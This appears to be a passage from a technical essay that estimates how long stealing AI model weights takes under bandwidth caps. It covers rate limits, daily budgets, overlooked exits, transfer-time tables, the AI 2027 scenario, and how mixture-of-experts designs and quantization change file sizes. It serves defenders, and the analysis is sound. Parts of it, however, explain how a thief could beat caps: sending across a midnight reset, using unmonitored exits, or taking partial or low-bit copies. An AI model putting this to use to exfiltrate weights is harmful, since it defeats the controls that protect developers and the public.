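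The simplest cap is a rate limit, which applies at every moment. Equipment can enforce it by delaying packets (shaping) or by dropping those that exceed the limit (policing). *SNAS* (2026) describes how the cloud data company Snowflake shapes its traffic. The software uses each packet's size and the configured rate to calculate the earliest time the packet may leave, and the operating system holds it until then. Sarpkaya and colleagues' circuits used policing, so senders had to resend the dropped packets. In the worst setup, resent packets took up an average of 15.1 percent of the nominal rate on the way to the cap. When the researchers also shaped the traffic before it reached the cap, resent packets took up at most 0.15 percent. Both methods limit how fast data leaves, but shaping disrupts legitimate traffic less.

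Under a daily volume budget, traffic can use the link's full speed until the day's allowance runs out, then must stop until the next day.

A token bucket falls between the two. The bucket fills with tokens at a steady rate r, up to a maximum of B, and each byte sent uses up one token. After a quiet period the bucket is full, so a burst of B bytes can leave at link speed. Once the bucket is empty, data can leave only as fast as new tokens arrive. The most that can get out in a time t, provided the link can carry it, is:

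**V = B + r × t**

The three caps can have the same long-run average and still allow very different amounts of data in an hour. The following figures are for a 1 Gbit/s link capped at an average of 100 GB a day, with a bucket that holds 50 GB. They ignore protocol overhead and assume the thief can use the whole cap, though ordinary traffic would take up some of it.

| Cap | Most in one hour | Most in 30 days |
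|---|---|---|
| Rate limit of 9.26 Mbit/s | 4.2 GB | 3 TB |
| Daily budget of 100 GB | 100 GB, or 200 GB across midnight | 3 TB, or 3.1 TB if the period starts partway through a day |
| Token bucket, 50 GB plus 100 GB a day | 54 GB | 3.05 TB |
| No cap | 450 GB | 324 TB |

The daily budget has the widest range because it resets at a fixed time. One day's allowance can leave just before midnight and the next day's just after, so 200 GB gets out in 27 minutes.

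For a large file, the choice of cap has little effect on the total time. The 2 TB example takes 20 days under the rate limit, 19.5 days with the token bucket, and just over 18 days under the daily budget if the transfer starts shortly before midnight. For a small file, the choice of cap can matter more than the average rate. A file of 65.3 GB, the size of the larger gpt-oss model, takes almost 16 hours under the rate limit, 3.7 hours with the token bucket, and nine minutes under the daily budget.

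Operators may still prefer a budget or a bucket, because legitimate traffic has busy and quiet hours. They can avoid the doubling at midnight by counting the bytes sent over the previous 24 hours rather than since the start of the day. That still lets 100 GB out in 13 minutes, so they may also want a rate limit. With a limit of 100 Mbit/s, sending the 100 GB takes at least 2.2 hours.

### Adding up the exits

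A data center usually has more than one way out, and a thief can use several of them at once. R is therefore the sum over all exits from the boundary:

**R = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ**

Each exit adds its cap or the link's own capacity, whichever is lower, to the total rate R, which can't exceed what the storage and internal network can supply. Suppose the operator limits the main link to 9.26 Mbit/s, expecting the 2 TB file to take 20 days, but overlooks a 100 Mbit/s line that a contractor uses for maintenance. R is then 109 Mbit/s, and the transfer takes 41 hours. If the overlooked line runs at 1 Gbit/s, the transfer takes 4.4 hours, and lowering the cap on the main link would make almost no difference. This is why *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends restricting and monitoring all outbound channels.

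The operator's choice of boundary determines which connections count as exits. If the cap applies at the edge of a secured enclave, a cable from the enclave to the company's office network is an exit, even though data crossing it hasn't left the company. The office network has its own internet connection, probably without a comparable cap.

Caps on individual machines also add up. In Snowflake's system, operators can set a bandwidth limit for each compute node. That prevents one machine from using too much of the network, but the total grows with the number of machines. If 1,000 servers each had a limit of 9.26 Mbit/s, together they could send 9.26 Gbit/s, and the 2 TB file would be out in 29 minutes unless a slower link limited the transfer. Similarly, if an operator has a backup link and allows 100 GB a day on each of its two outside links, the total is 200 GB a day, which cuts the 20 days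 to 10. To keep the 20 days, the operator has to count the traffic on both links against a single 100 GB budget or give each link half.

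## Transfer times for models of 300 gigabytes to 10 terabytes

The table below gives T = S / R for six file sizes and eight caps on outbound data. It assumes 100 percent efficiency, meaning that the thief fills the whole nominal rate with weight data and the link carries no protocol overhead or ordinary traffic. It also assumes that the file doesn't shrink before it leaves (k = 1) and that data flows steadily through the day under the two daily budgets.

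| Cap | 0.3 TB | 0.7 TB | 1 TB | 2 TB | 5 TB | 10 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 24 s | 56 s | 80 s | 2.7 min | 6.7 min | 13 min |
| 10 Gbit/s | 4 min | 9.3 min | 13 min | 27 min | 1.1 h | 2.2 h |
| 1 Gbit/s | 40 min | 1.6 h | 2.2 h | 4.4 h | 11 h | 22 h |
| 100 Mbit/s | 6.7 h | 16 h | 22 h | 1.9 days | 4.6 days | 9.3 days |
| 1 TB a day | 7.2 h | 17 h | 1 day | 2 days | 5 days | 10 days |
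| 10 Mbit/s | 2.8 days | 6.5 days | 9.3 days | 19 days | 46 days | 93 days |
| 100 GB a day | 3 days | 7 days | 10 days | 20 days | 50 days | 100 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 28 days | 65 days | 93 days | 185 days | 463 days | 926 days |

The 0.7 TB column applies to DeepSeek-V3's published files. The 2-trillion-parameter example takes up about 1 TB at 4 bits per parameter and 2 TB at 8 bits. A 10-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits would take up about 10 TB, the size in the last column. Transfer time is proportional to file size, so a 4 TB file takes twice as long as a 2 TB file.

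### From seconds to years

At 100 Gbit/s, every file in the table transfers within 15 minutes, probably before anyone could react. At 10 Gbit/s, only the two largest files take more than an hour. At 1 Gbit/s, most take hours, and even the 10 TB file takes less than a day.

Transfer times go from hours to days at around 100 Mbit/s. At that rate, files of up to 1 TB transfer within a day, and the 10 TB file takes nine days. At 10 Mbit/s, or with a limit of 100 GB a day, every transfer takes days, and files larger than about 3 TB take more than a month. At 1 Mbit/s, the smallest file takes four weeks and the largest takes two and a half years. Few companies that serve customers could work within 1 Mbit/s, which allows only 10.8 GB a day.

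The caps in the table range from 1 Mbit/s to 100 Gbit/s, and the file sizes range from 0.3 to 10 TB. Knowing the cap but not the size therefore narrows the transfer time to a 33-fold range, while knowing the size but not the cap leaves a 100,000-fold range. Lowering the cap from 1 Gbit/s to 30 Mbit/s lengthens the transfer by about the same factor as increasing the file size from 0.3 to 10 TB.

A real company has fewer daily transfer caps to choose from. If it is deciding between 100 GB and 1 TB a day, its choice changes the transfer time by a factor of ten. Model size could matter more, since a 10 TB model takes about 33 times as long to transfer as a 300 GB model under the same cap.

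The two budget rows hold only if data leaves at a steady rate, and a budget that resets at midnight doesn't ensure that. On a 1 Gbit/s link with a budget of 1 TB a day, the 2 TB file could leave in 4.4 hours instead of two days if 1 TB were sent just before midnight and 1 TB just after. The 0.3 TB file could leave in 40 minutes.

### Two cells worked through

The first example is DeepSeek-V3 at 1 Gbit/s, with its measured file size and the overhead of standard packets:

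1. The files hold 687.9 GB. Multiplying by eight gives 5.503 trillion bits.
2. After packet overhead, a 1 Gbit/s link delivers 949 Mbit/s of file data.
3. Dividing 5.503 trillion bits by 949 million bits per second gives about 5,800 seconds, or 97 minutes.

The table's entry for 0.7 TB is 93 minutes before rounding. Packet overhead adds about 5 percent to that time, and using the true file size, which is slightly under 0.7 TB, reduces it by almost 2 percent.

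The second example is the 2-trillion-parameter model under a budget of 100 GB a day:

1. In FP8, with scaling factors, each parameter takes 8.002 bits. The file is 2 trillion × 8.002 / 8 bytes, or 2,000.5 GB.
2. Suppose the company's meter counts whole packets of 1,500 bytes, of which 1,460 are file data. The budget then lets out 97.3 GB of the file a day.
3. Dividing 2,000.5 by 97.3 gives 20.6 days.

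The overhead adds about half a day to the 20 days in the table, whereas stealing a 4-bit copy would shorten the transfer by more than nine days.

### Published times for the same transfers

ESnet's *Network Requirements and Expectations*, a guide for scientists who move large datasets, lists transfer times for 1 TB of 20 minutes at 10 Gbit/s, 3 hours at 1 Gbit/s, 30 hours at 100 Mbit/s and 12.5 days at 10 Mbit/s. These are 35 to 50 percent longer than the times in the table, equivalent to using 67 to 74 percent of the link's capacity.

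The guide isn't entirely consistent. At its rate of 3 hours per terabyte, moving 10 TB would take 30 hours, but it also states that moving 10 TB in 24 hours requires only a 1 Gbit/s network, which agrees with the 22 hours in the table. ESnet's *Data Transfer Scorecard* gives the full-rate figure of 2.2 Gbit/s for moving 1 TB in an hour.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* estimates that stealing a 1 TB model would take about one day if "1000Gb" of traffic leaves per day. "Gb" means gigabits, and 1,000 gigabits is 125 GB, so the theft would take eight days. The intended unit is probably gigabytes, which would make the one-day estimate correct. The paper also claims that its detection method would extend the theft to more than 200 days, a slowdown of at least 200 times. That figure is based on the one-day estimate, so if the unit were gigabits, the theft would take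 more than 1,600 days.

### How far off an estimate can be

Transfer time is proportional to file size (S) and inversely proportional to the usable rate (R), so errors in the two multiply. If the file is half as large as an analyst thought and the usable rate is three times as high, the theft takes a sixth of the estimated time, or 3.3 days instead of 20.

A factor of two is a modest allowance for error in a closed model's size. Analysts usually estimate a closed model's parameter count from its speed and price, an approach called inference economics. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, puts the uncertainty of these estimates at a factor of two or more, because they depend on assumptions about the company's hardware and software.

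Li tried to avoid those assumptions by testing how many obscure facts a model can recall, such as the founding year of a little-known museum. A model can't deduce such facts, so it has to store them in its parameters. Li put about 1,300 questions to 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size raised the score by about 16 percentage points. Li then predicted each model's size using the results from the other 92. The prediction was within a factor of 2 for 72 percent of the models, and the 90 percent prediction interval was a factor of 3.2 in either direction.

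For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, this method gives about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, it gives 3.5 trillion, with an interval of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. At 8 bits per parameter, the interval for Claude Fable 5 corresponds to files of 1.1 to 11.2 TB, which would take 11 to 112 days to transfer at 100 GB a day. Even these wide intervals may be too narrow, since only two of the open models Li used for calibration are large enough to support estimates above about 1 trillion parameters. Some models also decline to answer when unsure, which lowers their scores, so Li treats the estimates for the more cautious models as lower bounds. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, is estimated at only 236 billion parameters.

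The usable rate is uncertain too. ESnet advises scientists to expect a quarter to a third of the capacity of a shared path with ordinary background traffic. An outsider may not know the capacity, so it is reasonable to allow for a factor of 3 uncertainty in the rate.

It's unlikely that both estimates are wrong by the full amount in the direction that shortens the theft. If the two errors are independent, a standard rule from NIST, the US measurement standards institute, gives the combined uncertainty. For a sum or difference of two quantities, the rule adds the squares of their uncertainties and takes the square root. Transfer time is a quotient, but its logarithm is a difference:

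**ln T = ln S − ln R**

The rule can therefore be applied to the logarithms. With a factor of 2 in size and a factor of 3 in rate:

**√((ln 2)² + (ln 3)²) = √(0.480 + 1.207) = 1.299**

**e^1.299 ≈ 3.7**

NIST also gives a version for products and quotients that uses percentage errors directly, but this approximation works well only when the errors are small, and a factor of 3 is too large.

For the 2 TB example at 100 GB a day, a combined factor of 3.7 turns the estimate of 20 days into a range of 5.5 to 73 days. At 1 Gbit/s, the estimate of 4.4 hours becomes a range of 1.2 to 16 hours. Other assumptions give these ranges:

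| Uncertainty in size | Uncertainty in rate | Combined factor | Range around 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 2 | 10 to 40 days |
| none | 3 | 3 | 6.7 to 60 days |
| 2 | 3 | 3.7 | 5.5 to 73 days |
| 3.2 | 3 | 5.0 | 4 to 99 days |
| 2 | 3, with both errors at their worst | 6 | 3.3 to 120 days |

Better information about the transfer rate narrows the estimate more than better information about file size. Removing the uncertainty in rate reduces the combined uncertainty factor from 3.7 to 2, while removing the uncertainty in size reduces it only to 3.

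The errors in R and S may not be independent, because a thief who faces a tight cap has more reason to accept a smaller, lower-quality copy. A low R may therefore come with a low S, in which case the two errors partly cancel. If they were perfectly correlated, the combined factor would be 3/2, or 1.5. This correlation makes the estimate more precise but hurts the defender, because cutting the cap to a tenth may then increase the transfer time less than tenfold.

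The calculation also treats the rate as equally likely to be too high or too low. That suits an outsider guessing at a company's cap, but the company itself knows the size of its files and the cap it enforces, and a thief who doesn't fill the cap only takes longer. The company's estimate would be too long mainly if the thief takes a smaller copy than expected or uses an exit the company has overlooked. A factor of 3 doesn't cover an overlooked exit. In the earlier example of a forgotten 100 Mbit/s maintenance line, the real rate was almost 12 times the intended one.

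### Checking the thefts in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, describe a fictional future in which China steals the weights of a leading American model in February 2027. In the current edition, the file is about 3 TB, and the active part of the theft takes less than two hours. If the transfer took up all of that time, the average rate would be:

**3 TB × 8 / 7,200 s = 3.3 Gbit/s**

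This is the minimum, because the two hours also include steps before the transfer. If only half an hour were left for the transfer, the rate would have to be 13.3 Gbit/s. The scenario's figures are much higher. About 25 servers each send around 1 GB per second, for a total of 200 Gbit/s, which would move the file in two minutes. The data center's total outbound capacity is about 100 GB per second, or 800 Gbit/s.

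The duration is plausible for a data center without a cap. The Massachusetts research data center described earlier has two outside links of 400 Gbit/s, totaling 800 Gbit/s as well. Transfers between the four American supercomputing centers averaged 6.0 to 13.4 Gbit/s before the centers made any improvements, so even the half-hour version needs no exceptional equipment. The 200 Gbit/s figure is harder to accept because it is more than twice the best average in the earlier table of long-distance transfers, and the receiving end would have to accept data at that rate. But the two-hour limit doesn't depend on that figure, since two hours is 60 times as long as a two-minute transfer.

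The file size is less certain. An earlier edition of *AI 2027* gives 2.5 TB for 5 trillion "half-precision" parameters. Half precision means 16 bits per parameter, so the file should have been 10 TB; 2.5 TB would mean 4 bits per parameter. A 10 TB theft would still fit into two hours at a rate of at least 11 Gbit/s.

A daily transfer cap would have changed the result far more than the error in file size. The 3 TB file takes 6.7 hours to transfer at 1 Gbit/s, but 30 days under a cap of 100 GB a day.

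In *AI 2027*, the fictional company has a newer model with a file of about 10 TB by May 2027, and it has closed many of its fast connections. A similar theft would then take more than three months. A 10 TB transfer that takes at least 91 days averages at most 110 GB a day, or 10.2 Mbit/s, which agrees with the table's 93 days for 10 TB at 10 Mbit/s.

This second figure is arithmetically correct but would be hard to achieve in practice, because all the remaining exits together could carry only about 10 Mbit/s, one 80,000th of the original 800 Gbit/s. A thief with access to a single 1 Gbit/s connection could copy out the 10 TB file in 22 hours. The scenario also keeps fast links between the data centers used for training, with extra monitoring and encryption, so the three-month estimate holds only if a thief can't get the file out through those links.

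These estimates also depend on the thief wanting the 10 TB version. The scenario compares the model to one with about 10 trillion parameters, which implies 8 bits per parameter. A copy stored at 4.25 bits per parameter would be 5.3 TB and would take about 48 days to transfer under the same cap.

That would fall short of the scenario's own standard. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, rates a company's security by the kinds of attacker it can stop, with 95 percent probability, from stealing the weights in under two months. Rearranging the formula gives the cap that such a standard requires:

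**R = S / T**

A transfer takes at least 60 days if the cap is no more than 167 GB a day for a 10 TB file, 88 GB for the 5.3 TB copy, 33 GB for the 2 TB example, or 5 GB for a 0.3 TB file.

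## How mixture-of-experts designs and parameter growth change the times

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has two parameter counts. The total count covers every parameter in the file, and the active count covers only the parameters used to process one token. In recent open models, the active count is often about a twentieth of the total. The compute needed to run the model depends mostly on the active count, but the time needed to steal it depends on the total. An analyst who uses the active count by mistake can underestimate the transfer time by a factor of about 20.

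### How an MoE layer works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, most of which have two parts. Attention lets the calculation for one token draw on earlier tokens. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token goes through the whole feed-forward network. An MoE layer replaces it with many smaller networks, the experts, and a router that assigns each token to a few of them:

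1. The router multiplies the numbers that represent the token by a small table of weights, which gives a score for each expert.
2. The software selects the m experts with the highest scores.
3. Those experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, with more weight for the higher scores.

Many designs add a shared expert that processes every token. For a token x, the layer then calculates:

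**output = E_shared(x) + g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + gₘEₘ(x)**

Each E is an expert, and each g is a weight that the router derives from the scores.

The French company Mistral AI released Mistral Large 4, a large mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, on October 29, 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model has 128 experts and uses four of them at each step, along with one shared expert. There are about 10.7 million ways to choose four experts out of 128, and the router selects a set for every token in every MoE layer.

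Most of DeepSeek-V3's parameters are in its experts. According to its published dimensions, the model has 58 MoE layers, each with 256 routed experts in addition to the shared ones. Each expert consists of three 7,168-by-2,048 weight matrices, or about 44 million parameters. The router picks eight experts per layer for each token.

| Part of DeepSeek-V3 | In the file | Used for one token |
|---|---|---|
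| Experts the router chooses from | 653.9 billion | 20.4 billion |
| Shared experts | 2.6 billion | 2.6 billion |
| Attention | 11.4 billion | 11.4 billion |
| Everything else | 3.1 billion | 2.2 billion |
| **Total** | **671 billion** | **about 37 billion** |

The last two figures match those DeepSeek gives for the whole model. Experts make up more than 97 percent of the file, and each token uses 1/32 of them.

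The number of experts doesn't determine the file size. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* describes a model that also has 128 experts and uses four per token, but has only 119 billion parameters because its experts are much smaller, it has fewer layers, or both.

### The same running cost, a much larger file

For each token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, plus more for attention over a long text. A dense model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 140 billion operations per token. Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters in total and 52 billion active, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), so it needs about 104 billion.

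| | Dense model at 16 bits | Mistral Large 4 at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 70 billion | 1.05 trillion |
| Active parameters | 70 billion | 52 billion |
| Operations per token | 140 billion | 104 billion |
| File size | 140 GB | 1.05 TB |
| Transfer time at 100 GB a day | 1.4 days | 10.5 days |

Mistral Large 4 does a quarter less computation per token than the comparison model, but its weights take 7.5 times as long to exfiltrate. They would take 15 times as long if both models used 8 bits per weight.

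ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, which covered the preview of Large 4 in early October, gives 49 billion active parameters. Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*, a guide to running the model on one's own hardware, states that the higher figure includes the embedding and output layers, which would plausibly explain the difference. The transfer time is the same either way, since both figures refer to the same file.

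Two other Mistral models have similar file sizes but need very different amounts of calculation. Mistral Medium 3.5 is dense, as NVIDIA notes in its description of a 4-bit version, and has 128 billion parameters. Mistral Small 4 has 119 billion, but only 6 billion are active, so it needs about a twentieth of the calculation. At 8 bits per parameter, the files would be 128 GB and 119 GB, and a thief limited to 100 GB a day would need a little over a day for either.

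A model's repository can be larger than the model itself. The repository for Mistral AI's *Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B* lists 267 GB of files and is labeled FP8, but 128 billion parameters at 8 bits should take up only 128 GB. The repository may contain two copies of the weights. If so, using its size for S would overestimate the transfer time by a factor of two.

Running an MoE model still requires memory for the whole file. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) explains that the inactive experts have to be available because the model uses different ones for different tasks. It also reports that Large 4 runs on a single Apple desktop computer with 512 GB of memory, at about 15 tokens per second. That version must have been compressed further than Mistral's own 4-bit files, which take up 610 GB. If the computer's memory bandwidth is the limit, a dense model of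 the same total size would generate less than one token per second.

A large file takes longer to steal, but a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model needs less compute to run than a dense model of the same size. A thief with modest hardware can therefore run a model whose file is very large.

### Whether part of the model would be enough

Since each token uses so few experts, a thief might hope to take only some of them. The 37 billion active parameters of DeepSeek-V3 would make a 37 GB file, which takes nine hours to transfer at 100 GB a day. But this set changes with every token. If the router picked experts at random, each token would leave 31 of every 32 experts in a layer unused, and the share still unused after n tokens would be:

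**(31/32)ⁿ**

The expected share of experts not yet used is 4 percent after 100 tokens. After 200 tokens, roughly the length of a long paragraph, it is 0.2 percent, or less than one expert in a layer of 256. Mistral Large 4 uses the same fraction of its experts per token, so the result also applies to it.

A thief could instead keep a fixed subset of the experts and run the model with only those. The next table shows how much that would save for DeepSeek-V3 at one byte per parameter. The last column gives the chance that all eight experts the router selects in a layer are among those kept, again assuming random picks.

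| Experts kept in each layer | File size | Time at 100 GB a day | All eight available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 671 GB | 6.7 days | always |
| 128 | 344 GB | 3.4 days | 1 in 290 |
| 64 | 181 GB | 1.8 days | 1 in 93,000 |
| none | 17 GB | 4.1 hours | never |

With half the experts missing, almost every token would lack at least one of its top-scoring experts in almost every layer. The model would still be of some use because the router can fall back on the experts with the next-highest scores, but its output would be worse, and only testing can establish by how much.

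Picking experts at random is also close to the worst case for the thief. DeepSeek trained its model to spread the work evenly across experts, but the model could still use a few experts heavily for one subject if the work evens out over all subjects. Someone who wants a model only for programming may therefore lose much less by leaving experts behind than someone who wants a general assistant. RAND warns that a quarter of the file might already give dangerous capabilities with some model designs, and that warning is hard to dismiss for an MoE.

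A defender can account for missing experts through the divisor k, as with any other way of shrinking the file. Leaving out half of DeepSeek-V3's experts gives k = 1.95. Also storing the remaining parameters at 4.25 bits would reduce the file to about 183 GB and the transfer time from 6.7 days to 1.8. A cautious estimate could reasonably include a factor of two for missing experts unless the company has tested its own model and found that leaving out experts severely degrades it.

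### Open models from 2024 to 2026

Open models give the most reliable figures, because anyone can count their parameters and measure their files. The table lists some large open models by release date.

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Format | File size | At 100 GB a day | At 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 123 billion | 123 billion | 16 bits (assumed) | 246 GB | 2.5 days | 33 min |
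| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | FP8 | 688 GB | 6.9 days | 1.5 h |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | MXFP4 | 65 GB | 16 h | 9 min |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion | FP8 | 675 GB | 6.8 days | 1.5 h |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | FP8 | 1.05 TB | 10.5 days | 2.3 h |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | NVFP4 | 610 GB | 6.1 days | 1.4 h |

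The file sizes for Large 2, Large 3 and the FP8 version of Large 4 are the parameter count multiplied by the bits per parameter. Unsloth lists the FP8 version of Large 4 at 1.1 TB, which is close enough to the calculated size for these estimates.

The switch from dense models to MoE had a larger effect than the growth that followed. Willison's *Mistral Large 2* gives the size of Large 2. eWeek's *Mistral 3 Launches for Open AI Era* calls its successor, Large 3, Mistral's first MoE since the Mixtral series, which implies that Large 2 was dense. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* lists 41 billion active parameters, a third of what Large 2 used for each token, but total parameters rose 5.5-fold. From Large 3 to Large 4, total parameters rose another 56 percent and active parameters rose 27 percent.

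Mistral Large 3 is almost exactly the same size as DeepSeek-V3, so their transfer times are nearly identical even though their expert layouts differ. NVIDIA reports that Large 3 has 128 experts per layer, about half as many as DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3.

The published size of the 4-bit version of Large 4 is about 610 GB, but the simple formula predicts 591 GB (1.05 trillion parameters at 4.5 bits each). For Large 3, the 4-bit conversion changed only the MoE weights and left everything else at its original precision, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *NVIDIA-Accelerated Mistral 3 Open Models Deliver Efficiency, Accuracy at Any Scale*. If Mistral did the same for Large 4, keeping about 13 billion parameters at 16 bits would account for the difference.

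gpt-oss-120b is the exception to the growth in the table. It came out eight months after DeepSeek-V3 with about a sixth of the parameters, and half the bits for most of them. OpenAI also had larger models that it didn't release, so this file shows how small a useful model can be, not how large OpenAI's best model was.

### Evidence on closed models

A statement from the developer is the best evidence outsiders can get about a closed model, and such statements are rare. Elon Musk, who heads xAI, has said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 have 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. At 100 GB a day, these counts correspond to the following times:

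| Parameters | At 4.25 bits | At 8 bits | At 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 trillion | 16 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| 6 trillion | 32 days | 60 days | 120 days |

Musk should know the true parameter count, but nobody outside the company can check it, and he may have reasons to make the models sound impressive. Even with an exact count, outsiders would not know the format in which the weights are stored.

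Estimates from speed are weaker because speed depends on the active parameters, which the chips must read from memory to produce each token. Fast output therefore suggests few active parameters, though a company can also speed up its model by spreading it over more chips. Greenblatt used this reasoning for o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI that produced 220 tokens per second. He thought it might have fewer than 50 billion active parameters, and guessed "with very low confidence" that it had 100 billion in total.

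Estimating a model's total parameter count from its active count is the hard part. In the open MoE models described here, the total is 16 to 23 times the active count. If o1-mini really had 50 billion active parameters and a similar design, its total would be 0.8 to 1.15 trillion. At 8 bits per parameter and 100 GB a day, stealing the weights would then take 8 to 12 days, compared with one day for a model of 100 billion parameters. Greenblatt's lower guess could still be right, since 50 billion was his upper limit, but the model's speed alone isn't enough to tell.

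Prices have the same weakness, and the company's profit margin is a further unknown. Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4. If it had kept the weights secret, an outsider who worked out perfectly from this price how much computation each token needs would have arrived at about 52 billion parameters. Mistaking that for the total parameter count would have led them to estimate a 52 GB file and a transfer time of 12.5 hours, when the real time is 10.5 days.

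Li's method of testing models on obscure facts may be better for estimating total parameters. A model can store facts in experts that most tokens never use, so the number of facts it knows should track its total parameter count more closely than its active count. If GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, Li's central estimate, transferring its weights would take 25 days at 4.25 bits per parameter or 47 days at 8 bits.

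### More parameters, fewer bits

More parameters lengthen a theft, and fewer bits per parameter shorten it. If a developer doubles the number of parameters N and halves the bits b, the time doesn't change, apart from overhead:

**T = (2N × b/2) / (8 × R) = (N × b) / (8 × R)**

Models with 1 trillion parameters at 16 bits, 2 trillion at 8 bits and 4 trillion at 4 bits each have a 2 TB weight file, which takes 20 days to transfer at 100 GB a day. Scaling factors would add about a day for the 4-bit model.

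Between December 2024 and April 2026, DeepSeek's largest open model grew from 671 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, an increase of 140 percent. The transfer time grew much less for the chat version of the newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because it stores its experts at 4 bits per parameter. At 4.25 bits throughout, the file would be 850 GB, and the layers that DeepSeek kept at higher precision make it somewhat larger. At 100 GB a day, the transfer takes about 8.5 days, roughly a day and a half longer than the 6.9 days for DeepSeek-V3. The base model, stored mostly at 8 bits, would take about 16 days.

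Mistral's files grew faster. Total parameters went from 123 billion to 1.05 trillion in 27 months, doubling about every nine months. Assuming 16 bits per parameter for Large 2 and 8 for Large 4, file size doubled about every 13 months. With the 610 GB version of Large 4, the doubling time is 21 months. Three models from one company are too few to establish a trend, and the switch to MoE caused most of the increase.

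Developers can halve the number of bits per parameter only a few times. Going from 16 bits to 4.25 is slightly less than two halvings, which would offset about 17 months of parameter growth at Mistral's rate. Large developers have already made much of this reduction.

Quantizing below 4 bits per parameter can shrink the files somewhat further. Spider's Web reports a 298 GB version of Large 4 from the community around llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. Unsloth offers a "2-bit" version of 378 GB and a "1-bit" version of about 230 GB, though these files actually average 2.9 and 1.75 bits per parameter. At 100 GB a day, the "1-bit" version takes 2.3 days to transfer, less than a quarter of the time for the FP8 files.

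Unsloth reports that the 378 GB version keeps 95 percent of "top-1 accuracy" and the 230 GB version 91 percent. This probably means how often the compressed model's first choice for the next token agrees with the original's. If so, the smaller version would differ on about one token out of 11. Many such differences are harmless, but they could add up over a long programming task. These are a vendor's measurements of its own product and don't show how well the model completes whole tasks, but they are a reason not to treat 4 bits as the smallest useful format.

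### Greenblatt's second thoughts

Greenblatt's original argument assumed that the best models would become much larger. He supposed that GPT-4 took up about 1 TB after compression and that each new generation would use about 100 times as much computing power for training. Under the "Chinchilla" rule, which DeepMind published in 2022, the best use of more computing power is to increase parameters and training data by the same factor. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so 100 times as much means ten times the parameters and ten times the data. GPT-5 would then take up 10 TB and GPT-6 would take up 100 TB. At 100 GB a day, stealing the three models would take 10 days, 100 days and almost three years, respectively.

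He warned that this ignored efficiency improvements, which could make GPT-6 considerably smaller. The warning was sensible, because even the top of Li's interval for GPT-5.5, 15.1 trillion parameters, gives a file of only 15 TB at 8 bits, and the central estimate gives less than 5 TB.

In a later note on the post, Greenblatt wrote that the strategy looked "somewhat less compelling" because models had recently become smaller, particularly at OpenAI. Reasoning models strengthened the incentive to shrink models, because they generate many more tokens per answer by writing out intermediate steps, so a developer saves more by making each token cheaper. He added that his view had changed less than it might seem, because companies usually don't need to send those intermediate steps to the user. The note didn't revise his estimates of 25 and 60 percent.

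The incentive he describes applies mainly to active parameters. In a dense model, making tokens cheaper requires a smaller file. In an MoE, the developer can cut the active count while increasing the total, as Mistral did between Large 2 and Large 3. Greenblatt had noted that MoE models might help the defender because they have relatively more parameters. Memory for the inactive experts still costs money, so developers also have some incentive to limit the total, but a much weaker one than the cost per token suggests.

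The open models released since then fit this account better than they fit a general decline in size. The largest files from Mistral and DeepSeek have grown since 2024, but far more slowly than tenfold per generation, the assumption that made the original case look so strong.

### Transfer times over the next three years

The following projections start from the standard 2 TB file and keep the cap at 100 GB a day. They illustrate different growth rates and are not forecasts. The first row uses the 13-month doubling time of Mistral's files. The second row keeps that doubling time but assumes the developer also halves the bits per parameter once, during the first year.

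| File size | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 13 months | 20 days | 38 days | 72 days | 136 days |
| Same, with one halving of bits | 20 days | 19 days | 36 days | 68 days |
| Stays the same | 20 days | 20 days | 20 days | 20 days |
| Halves every year | 20 days | 10 days | 5 days | 2.5 days |

Halving the bits per parameter once delays file-size growth by 13 months but doesn't stop it. To keep the file size constant while parameters double every year, an 8-bit model would have to go to 4 bits, then 2, then 1. A flat file size over three years would therefore probably mean that parameter growth had also slowed.

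To keep the transfer time at 20 days, a company would have to adjust its cap as file sizes change. With the growth in the first row, it could raise the cap to 190 GB a day after one year and 680 GB after three, which would leave more room for customer traffic if that also grows. If files halve every year, it would have to lower the cap to 50 GB a day after one year and 12.5 GB after three.

A company's largest model may double in size while its new small model becomes as capable as last year's largest. If the older model was dangerous enough to protect, so is the small one, which is much quicker to steal. Under a shared upload cap of 100 GB a day, a 2 TB flagship takes 20 days to steal, while a 100 GB model that can do most of the same work takes one day. Greenblatt expected upload limits to work less well for weaker models, which companies often train to be small and cheap and then use to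 generate far more text.

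## How ordinary output traffic limits how low a cap can go

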